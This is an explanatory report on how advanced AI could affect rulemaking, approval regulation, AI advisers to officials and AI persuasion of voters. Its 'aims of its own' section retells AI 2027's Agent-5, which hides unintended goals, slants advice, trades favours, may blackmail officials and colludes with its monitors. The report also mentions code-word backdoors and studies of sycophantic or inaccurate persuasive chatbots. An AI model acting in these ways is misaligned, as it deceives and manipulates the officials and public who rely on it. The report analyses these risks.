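# How advanced AI might change governments, regulation and approval processes

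## What is being predicted, and how rules and approvals work today

This report is about which parts of a government would change, and how fast, if AI could do most of its thinking work. Much of what a state does is work of this kind, such as reading applications, weighing evidence, writing rules, defending those rules in court and advising ministers. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most of these tasks, could in principle do a large share of it. But procedures that legislators and judges built around human officials determine whether AI is allowed to do this work and whether what it produces counts as a lawful decision.

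METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original measurements, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026). Government work includes both verifiable tasks and matters of judgement, often in the same case. For example, officials can verify that a factory's application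 is complete, but they have to judge whether its jobs justify its pollution.

### Three layers of rules

Most of the forecasts are about the United States, so American terms come up most often. But nearly every modern state sorts its rules into the same three layers, which differ in who can change them.

Statutes, the laws that a legislature passes, rank above all other rules except constitutions. In the United States, both houses of Congress must vote for a statute and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto. Statutes tend to be general. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for common pollutants at levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.

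Regulations fill that gap. An agency writes them using power delegated by the legislature. A valid regulation binds people and courts to the same extent as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency can change its regulations, but only within the limits of the statute that authorizes them. The president can influence the agency through executive orders and by choosing who runs it. The president's power to choose agency heads grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Caputo interprets the ruling as one of several that move authority from agencies to presidents, judges and Congress.

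Individual decisions are the lowest level and by far the most numerous. An official may grant a permit, refuse a visa, approve a drug or ask for more tests. Statutes and regulations limit the official's choices but leave some room for judgment, which lawyers call administrative discretion. The official, a superior, an appeal body or a judge can change a single decision without changing the rule behind it.

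Different obstacles limit AI's effect at each layer. An agency head can often order the use of software to sort visa applications, but a new statute needs a legislative majority however quickly someone drafts it.

### How an agency makes a rule

Rulemaking is the legal procedure by which an agency writes, changes or repeals a regulation. In the United States, most of the procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a regulation as to create one, which matters for anyone who expects AI to clear away old rules.

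1. The agency gathers evidence and drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, the draft goes to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which generally finishes its review within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and names the legal authority for it.

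2. The public comments. Anyone may write in, from a trade association with forty pages of modelling to a citizen with one angry sentence. The Act sets no minimum period, though an executive order recommends at least 60 days, and the agency must consider all "relevant matter presented", as the official chart *Reg Map 2020* (2020) sets out.

3. The agency publishes a final rule with its reasons. It revises the draft, sends it to the White House again (the second review can take 45 days), responds to the comments and states its legal basis. The rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Congress can still strike it down by passing a resolution that the president signs.

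4. The courts review it. People or firms whom the rule harms can sue. Judges check that the agency had the power to act and followed the steps, and that its reasons hold together on the evidence it collected. They do not usually ask whether they would have chosen the same rule.

Judges now defer less to agencies at that last step. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference on questions of law in *Loper Bright* (2024), so an agency now has to convince a court that its reading is the best one.

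Caputo shows how burdensome the procedure is with the EPA's recent revision of its limit on PM2.5, the fine, soot-like particles in the air. To change one number, the agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments, and published a 200-page preamble, where the Administrative Procedure Act asks for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

Compulsory waiting can account for only about a fifth of those three years. A 90-day White House review, a 60-day comment period, a 45-day second review and a final 30-day wait add up to 225 days. Most of the rest presumably went on analysing studies, reading comments and drafting answers that would survive a lawsuit, and AI might shorten that work a good deal. A president could shorten most of the waiting with a new executive order, because the statute requires only the final 30 days.

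Agencies can also skip the comment stage when they find "good cause", for instance in an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an audit that the Government Accountability Office prepared for a Senate subcommittee, reports that they still do. Agencies need no comment period for policy statements, which announce how an agency intends to use its powers without binding anyone.

Caputo argues that the procedure grew long because judges, legislators and voters could not follow the work of the experts whom governments hired to deal with complicated technology. Since they could not easily check the substance, they demanded things they could check, such as a written record and published reasons. Over the decades these demands piled up until the procedure itself became hard to follow. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap", because governments have tended to gain capability at the expense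 of accountability, or the reverse. This is one scholar's reading of a long history, but it explains why simply deleting steps is risky, because most of them stand in for oversight that nobody found an easier way to do.

### Approval before sale

Many regulations let people act without prior permission and punish those who break the rules. Under approval regulation, a product or project may not go ahead until an authority has examined evidence and approved it. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) gives a stricter definition for products. A regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product before marketing it, then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may sell all or part of what it has developed.

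Under this definition, a veto alone does not qualify. Many governments make a business pay a fee or fill in a form before it opens, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects food but does not review most new food products before sale. Carpenter counts neither as approval regulation. The standard example of approval regulation is new medicines. A company tests a molecule on animals and then on people in successive trials, while the FDA follows the results. The company then submits a very large file, which the agency uses to make its decision.

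The simplest argument for the system is what happened without it. In 1937 the American company Massengill sold an early antibiotic in liquid form, using a solvent chemically related to antifreeze. The antibiotic worked, but the company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and over 100 people died, as Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* recounts. At the time, the FDA could act against a drug only after it had gone on sale. In 1938 Congress gave the agency power to review every new drug before it was sold.

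Carpenter argues that regulation gives companies an incentive to produce evidence that the market alone would not have paid for. A regulator probably sets a higher standard than a company would set for itself, so the company runs more experiments to meet it. Because of patents, a drug company also earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it must keep returning to the same regulator and has good reason to behave well.

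He takes no position on whether the bargain is worth the cost, which depends partly on how much the extra information is worth to everyone else, and he doubts that drug-style approval would suit AI models themselves. He says the main cost is the experiments that come before the agency's decision, and that the decision itself costs much less. Any forecast that AI will speed up approvals has to account for this, because software that reads the company's file in an hour doesn't shorten the trials.

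### The worry about reviewers who only get stricter

Critics of approval fear the opposite failure from Massengill's, that review will delay or block useful things. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology and industry, describes a cycle in which a disaster leads a government to set up a review, a second disaster happens despite it, and everyone concludes that the review was too lax. Regulators have little reason to resist this, because they take the blame when something goes wrong but almost none for delay, and they get no credit for the useful things they let through.

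Medicines again provide the clearest history. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in Europe gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide, which severely harmed about 10,000 infants. The FDA's existing review had kept the drug off the American market, but the scare still gave Congress the votes to tighten the law. From 1962, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The new law also lengthened the FDA's review period from 60 days to 180. Under the 1938 act, a drug was approved automatically if the agency missed the deadline. The 1962 law ended this, so a shortage of reviewers now led to a queue.

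A single official's caution can also delay an approval. A former FDA official recalled that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything later went wrong. By his account, the review was already done, so faster reviewing would not have helped.

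A critic picked each of these cases because it went badly. The newsletter concedes that building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have made people safer without killing their industries. Rules can also become less strict. Caputo points out that in *Seven County* (2025) the Supreme Court reduced the procedural burden of environmental analysis, one of the reviews critics complain about most. The critics' cases do support the narrower claim that officials often delay for reasons that have little to do with how fast anyone can read.

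### AI 2027 and the forecasts of rapid change

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is one of the most widely discussed forecasts of rapid change. It is a story told in short dated chapters, from clumsy digital assistants in mid-2025 to systems that surpass people at every task during 2027. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from over 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and the plot splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The five writers aimed to predict accurately and say they are not recommending either course. Even they expected government to be slow at first. In the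 chapter on late 2026, the US Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain directly, but its bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow the work. In November 2025 they added a note saying that they did not know when such AI would arrive, that 2027 had been their single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later.

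Their dates have since moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, which they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely that AI would outdo the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved them most. It estimated that progress at the company was about twice its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders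 cannot check that estimate.

Forecasters who agree that AI will soon be able to do white-collar work, including nearly all of an agency's desk work, still disagree about what will happen to the agency. Some expect laws, approval steps and cautious officials to hold AI's effects to the pace of human decisions, perhaps for decades. Others expect AI to remake institutions within years, as governments rewrite or suspend their rules to keep up with rivals. Still others fear that whoever controls the AI will capture the institutions, or that officials will keep signing decisions they no longer understand until their authority is only a formality. More than one of these could happen in the same country, since an agency might hand its permit decisions to software in a month while the law governing those permits goes unchanged for a generation.

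## AI advisers to leaders and officials

The supervisor who refused to sign the insulin approval might have signed it if something had protected him from blame. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might play out, thinks AI advisers could give officials that protection and show leaders what is blocking their plans. He made this case in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

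### How an adviser would change policy

Shulman argues that AI advisers could help leaders achieve goals they already have. A president may badly want a vaccine and still get it late because he does not understand the technology, cannot tell which rule, office or person is causing the delay, and has too few trusted experts to put one in every place that matters. An AI adviser could read reports from every level of government, forecast the result of each option and identify the cause of the delay. Software is cheap to copy, so the shortage of trusted experts would also disappear.

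Officials also tend to choose whatever is least likely to get them fired, which is usually caution. If everybody accepts that a public AI system, which Shulman calls "HonestGPT", gives the best available estimate, an official who follows it has a good defence when things go badly. An official who ignores it is worse off than if it didn't exist, because voters can look up what it recommended.

A leader can use a private adviser to find obstacles even if nobody else believes it. But an adviser protects officials from blame only if the people who might blame them believe it too.

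### The COVID-19 example

Shulman estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused more than $10 trillion in damage. Even a 1% annual chance of a loss that large would justify spending about $100 billion a year on prevention, which is roughly what he thinks governments should have been willing to spend. By his account, local officials in Wuhan may have held back early reports because a panic could have hurt their careers. An AI adviser that all their superiors trusted would have made it safer for them to raise the alarm.

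In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed its own COVID-19 test, botched it, and meanwhile stopped others from testing. Without tests, local health workers could not trace contacts properly or even see how far the virus had spread. Shulman imagines an AI adviser that shows the president how this delay will hurt his chances of re-election, giving him a reason to overrule the agency.

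Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme, paid for mass production of vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. It was large by past standards, but Shulman thinks that spending at least ten times more would have been worth it to end lockdowns even slightly sooner. He estimates that European governments, which haggled over prices, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Fear of embarrassment held officials back, because paying for a vaccine that fails looks wasteful, while hardly anyone blames an official for buying too little. A forecast that voters could read for themselves might have evened out the blame.

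His last case is the challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Shulman thinks such trials could have brought vaccines months earlier. The adviser would have listed the obstacles, such as quibbles over which version of the virus to use, or a commission that went home for the weekend when it could have decided three days sooner. It would then have told the president something like "if you cancel this regulation, these outcomes will happen".

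A president who hears this still has to get the regulation repealed, which is slow outside an emergency, and he cannot repeal a statute on his own. The example is also an easy one, because we now know that the vaccines worked, whereas an adviser in early 2020 would have had to judge the odds. President Trump's wish for a vaccine before the election also happened to match what the public needed, but an equally capable adviser would help a leader with worse goals too.

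### Whether anyone can know the answers

Wiblin raised an objection he expected from sceptics, that some questions about society have no knowable answer, however clever the adviser, at least without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people forecast such matters better than others, so there must be some skill involved. He added that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI would put vastly more effort into the same work.

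Evidence since 2024 supports him on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In early 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July several systems were statistically level with them, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

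In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the man in Texas who developed the winning system spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI firm charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

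In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the parity claim. The human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. The institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and when the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, it only matched the market. A finance minister can already look up market prices, so an adviser that repeats them adds little.

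Metaculus has also matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. The professionals did better in all four quarterly comparisons, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), but the most recent covered the second quarter of 2025, so even that result is old for this field. AI has probably caught up with individual experts on questions that resolve within months. There is less reason to think it has caught up with a good human team.

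Policy advice mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as "If you cancel this regulation, these outcomes will happen." In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains why skill at ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones. About a year before his post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Researchers there told him they expect gradual improvement and that AI is probably still behind the top humans.

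Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A forecast that the economy will probably be bad if the Democrats win may be true only because a bad economy helps the opposition, in this case the Democrats, to win. It doesn't show whether a Democratic government would harm the economy. An adviser has to predict what a decision would cause, and nobody can rerun an election to check such a prediction. The institute is therefore testing AI on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Long-range forecasts are also unchecked, because not enough time has passed to score them. Shulman's reply therefore holds for forecasts of the next few months, but it remains only a reasonable hope for predictions of what a given decision would cause, which are his adviser's main job.

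### Who would believe the adviser

People often reject sources with excellent records, and Wiblin asked why they would treat an AI differently. Shulman answered that leaders do not need everyone to believe the AI, because a president can use a system that his allies built or checked and act on its advice through the powers he already has.

That answer works for finding obstacles but not for avoiding blame, since a private adviser can't shield an official from voters who distrust it. Only 4% of the British public would trust AI to make government decisions, according to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?*. People might accept AI advice more readily, but for now politicians who use AI seem to attract blame. In September 2026 a newspaper embarrassed the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, by revealing that AI had written many of his social media posts, including one commemorating a plane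 crash, though he plans to carry on (The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*).

Shulman suggests that the public could come to trust AI advice if models built by political rivals agreed. Computer scientists on the left and right could each train a model only to make accurate predictions, then inspect its inner workings to see what it treats as true. If the models all gave the same answer, voters with no technical knowledge would have a reason to believe it, just as they have a reason to believe geologists about the age of the dinosaurs because geologists of every religion agree on it.

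Rival systems can also agree because they make the same mistake. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party to support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attributed this to the information the systems could reach online, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Shulman's argument concerns inspected models and these were ordinary chatbots, so the result does not refute him. But it does mean that agreement is weak evidence of a right answer when the systems learn from the same sources.

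A developer can train an AI adviser to behave normally until it meets a secret code word, and Shulman admitted in 2024 that governments would have great difficulty ruling this out in a system from another company or country. Rivals also need access to such systems. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* whether a president could claim one as a kind of weapon and keep it from opponents.

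### Opponents who want failure

Parties competing for power could also use AI advisers to obstruct each other. Many Democrats were sceptical of a rushed vaccine while Trump was running for re-election, and Wiblin asked whether they would have consulted their own AI advisers on how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most people would find such sabotage appalling, and that it helps a party only when voters blame the wrong side. Voters with a good AI adviser could ask which party would leave them better off in four years, and could distinguish the damage caused by a hurricane from the damage caused by a bungled response. He thinks that if even 5% of voters took the answers seriously and switched sides, the effect would be enormous.

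The arithmetic is correct. In an election that would be tied if this 5% bloc split evenly, moving the whole bloc to one party would make the result 52.5 to 47.5, a wider margin than the popular vote in any of the last three US presidential elections.

The politics is more doubtful. The bloc would have to trust the same adviser, and the adviser would have to answer the kind of causal question that AI has not yet proved it can answer. Parties would also adapt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that campaign strategists already look for ways to get better treatment from the chatbots that voters consult, and a party that wanted to obstruct would have its own adviser to help hide the obstruction. This is the weakest of Shulman's replies, because it assumes that the public's advisers will be better at exposing sabotage than the politicians' advisers are at concealing it.

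### An adviser with aims of its own

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, officials get an adviser as capable as Shulman's, but the system, called Agent-5, hides aims that its makers never intended. By December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and nearly all of them do so for hours a day. Within a few months most senior officials trust it as an adviser, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend at once.

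In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 quietly uses its position as an adviser to play down arguments for anything against its interests. It also trades favours, for instance by telling one official that a certain senator wants something and might support the official's agenda in return. It mostly obeys the rules, and might blackmail a stubborn official only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. By mid-2028 people still have to approve the big decisions, but they almost always accept its recommendation.

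AI 2027 deliberately leaves out mind control. It doubts that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and it acknowledges that readers find such claims hard to believe. Agent-5, the scenario's superintelligence, instead does ordinary lobbying extremely well, giving better advice and reacting faster than any human lobbyist. Many officials are easy to persuade because they already believe that it is safe and are worried about voters, job losses and China. AI 2027 says that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and that the scenario probably understates the danger.

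This choice makes the story more believable, because lobbyists sway officials every day without any special powers. But the plot then depends on nobody contradicting Agent-5. A human lobbyist usually faces others who are paid to argue the opposite. In the story, the older systems that should monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or colluding with it, and the Chinese system that sees through it strikes a deal instead of warning anyone. A government would be safer taking advice from several competing systems, provided they did not share faults or cooperate.

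Officials could not use track records to tell Shulman's honest adviser from Agent-5, because both would be right whenever someone could check. Agent-5 would slant its advice only where nobody could check. Shulman proposes testing for deception directly. Researchers would write rules for good reasoning, train an AI to deceive people without breaking those rules, and tighten the rules until the deception failed. In 2024 he described this as the distant goal of research that had so far made only incremental progress.

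Knowing a subject well may help protect officials from slanted AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI adviser that may tilt its answers, and finds that better-informed people receive more informative and less politically tilted advice. If that carries over to government, a minister in the first weeks of a new job is more exposed to tilted advice than a civil servant who has run the programme for ten years.

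### What officials use AI for now

In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and the same share as for experts and web searches (Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). In March 2026 the Senate cleared three chatbots for official work such as research and briefing material, though its policy keeps AI out of decision-making (Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*).

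Leaders and ministers differ in how much they use AI. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, says he uses it regularly (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). In Britain, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice while he was technology secretary. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used a chatbot for ministerial business since they took office in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information reply (Tech.eu, *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business*, 2026).

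*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) draws on dozens of interviews with officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymous, and reports that AI now summarises ministers' briefings. AI may therefore influence even ministers who never use a chatbot, by selecting which facts appear in their briefings.

Legislators' use of AI is easier to see, though it is mostly for help with wording. Journalists using detection software found that 68 of the 150 members of the Dutch parliament had given speeches containing AI-generated text. All 68 acknowledged using AI, but said that it mainly improved their sentences, shortened texts or refined their arguments (Anews' *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (2026)). Sometimes the help is closer to advice. During question period in September, the Canadian MP Scott Reid asked an AI system which rule a heckler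 was breaking so that he could report it to the clerk, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026).

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI advice changes what officials decide. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a study of German and Swiss officials, had to rely on earlier research, attempts to get data through transparency rules, and small tests of chatbots. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen writes that the main challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate.

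Experiments outside government give mixed results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Donations did not differ between the groups. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant completed ten of thirty tasks, which ranged from investing money to supporting public policies. The model slanted its advice towards what people already favoured, but a flattering reply can still contain enough overlooked facts and counterarguments to improve the final choice.

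A donation depends largely on the donor's own values, so advice may influence it less than most other decisions. An official deciding whether to overrule an agency on a technical point has far more to learn from an adviser than a donor does, and is less able to notice when the advice is biased.

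## Persuading the public

Even if an AI adviser convinces a president, a statute changes only if legislators vote for it, and most of them want to be re-elected. Any forecast in which laws change quickly therefore has to explain why voters would accept the changes. AI could be part of the explanation if it can change voters' minds. It might persuade them that drug trials take too long, or that AI needs a licensing law as strict as the one for drugs. The lobbying in *AI 2027* goes straight to officials, and AI can also write comments to agencies in bulk, but neither is aimed at the voters legislators have to face.

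In most studies of AI persuasion, people rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again. Researchers then compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. An effect of 10 points means the average final rating was 10 points higher than the control group's. That could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot.

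### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models that had been told to argue for one side of a political issue. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, the conversations shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more in another.

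Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The later training that shapes how a model answers mattered more, since two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Another method used a second model, trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. This raised the score of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o releases. Groups with little money could therefore build persuasive AI, whatever safeguards large companies put into their own products.

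In these experiments, giving the model personal details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view added only 0.4 points on average, though many people worry most about AI that tailors its arguments to each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in the United States that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

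The quantity of information made much more difference. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to offer lots of facts and evidence. Those models moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked worse than just telling them to be persuasive. Each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

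Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but telling the newer GPT-4o to pack in facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model became less accurate but no more convincing when the researchers told it to make up information.

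### Dialogues with voters

In the United States, voters' choice of candidate was harder to move than their views on issues. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Trump supporters who talked to the Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

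Similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. David Rand, a senior author on the research, told reporters that roughly one in ten people there switched their vote. He told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Americans may have moved less because most had made up their minds about Trump years earlier.

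The chatbot was also less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. Its effect fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent, although the researchers had told every chatbot to be accurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

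*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm could persuade members of the public by text on ten policy questions. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the questions, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9, while the AI systems moved them by 13 to 14. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

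The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, which improved their results only slightly. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Its normal replies were 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

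This probably explains why *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. The researchers had told their chatbot to listen and build rapport, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation.

The methods that get people to act seem to differ from those that change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Arguments full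 of facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but collected the fewest signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while it won signatures mainly from people who already agreed.

Getting sympathisers to act may be the more useful of these abilities for someone who wants to change a law, because legislators hear mostly from people who sign, write and turn up. But signing takes little effort, and the result may not carry over to actions that take more. Giving money is a slightly harder test. In the experiment with the canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

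### From a paid survey to real politics

Researchers paid nearly all of these people to take part, whereas real voters usually have no such reason to keep talking. Chen and colleagues also tried to recruit people as a campaign would have to, with adverts on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They showed 8,253 people an offer of $1 to talk to a chatbot, and got only 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages.

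In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) raised the possibility that AI messages for both sides would cancel out. The chatbots in the election experiments could move voters in either direction, so two equally equipped campaigns might well end up where they started. The effects would not cancel if AI companies decided which positions their models may argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of debaters that the companies would then gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

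People do not seem to mind that the persuader is a machine. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot that voters associate with a party, or with a company that wants fewer rules, would probably be less persuasive when arguing for deregulation.

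Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the American effect lasted that long, but when they compared the Harris and Trump groups directly at the follow-up, most of the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The longest follow-up, in the contest with debaters and canvassers, came after five to ten months, which is often less time than Congress takes to pass a bill. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

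### From points to national opinion

The change in national opinion is the effect on each person multiplied by the share of people who have the conversation. Chen and colleagues provide both figures. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents was about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group straight after a conversation, and 5 points higher about a month later.

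If a campaign showed the $1 offer to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, and they responded at the rate seen in the test, about 1.1 million would have a conversation of at least two messages. If the 5-point effect holds, the campaign would have gained about 57,000 supporters a month later, or 0.02% of adults. Even if the vote were the next day, when the effect was still 13 points, the gain would be only about 0.06% of adults.

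The researchers estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, against $100 for video adverts. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life while adverts keep only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per voter persuaded.

### Chatbots that people already use

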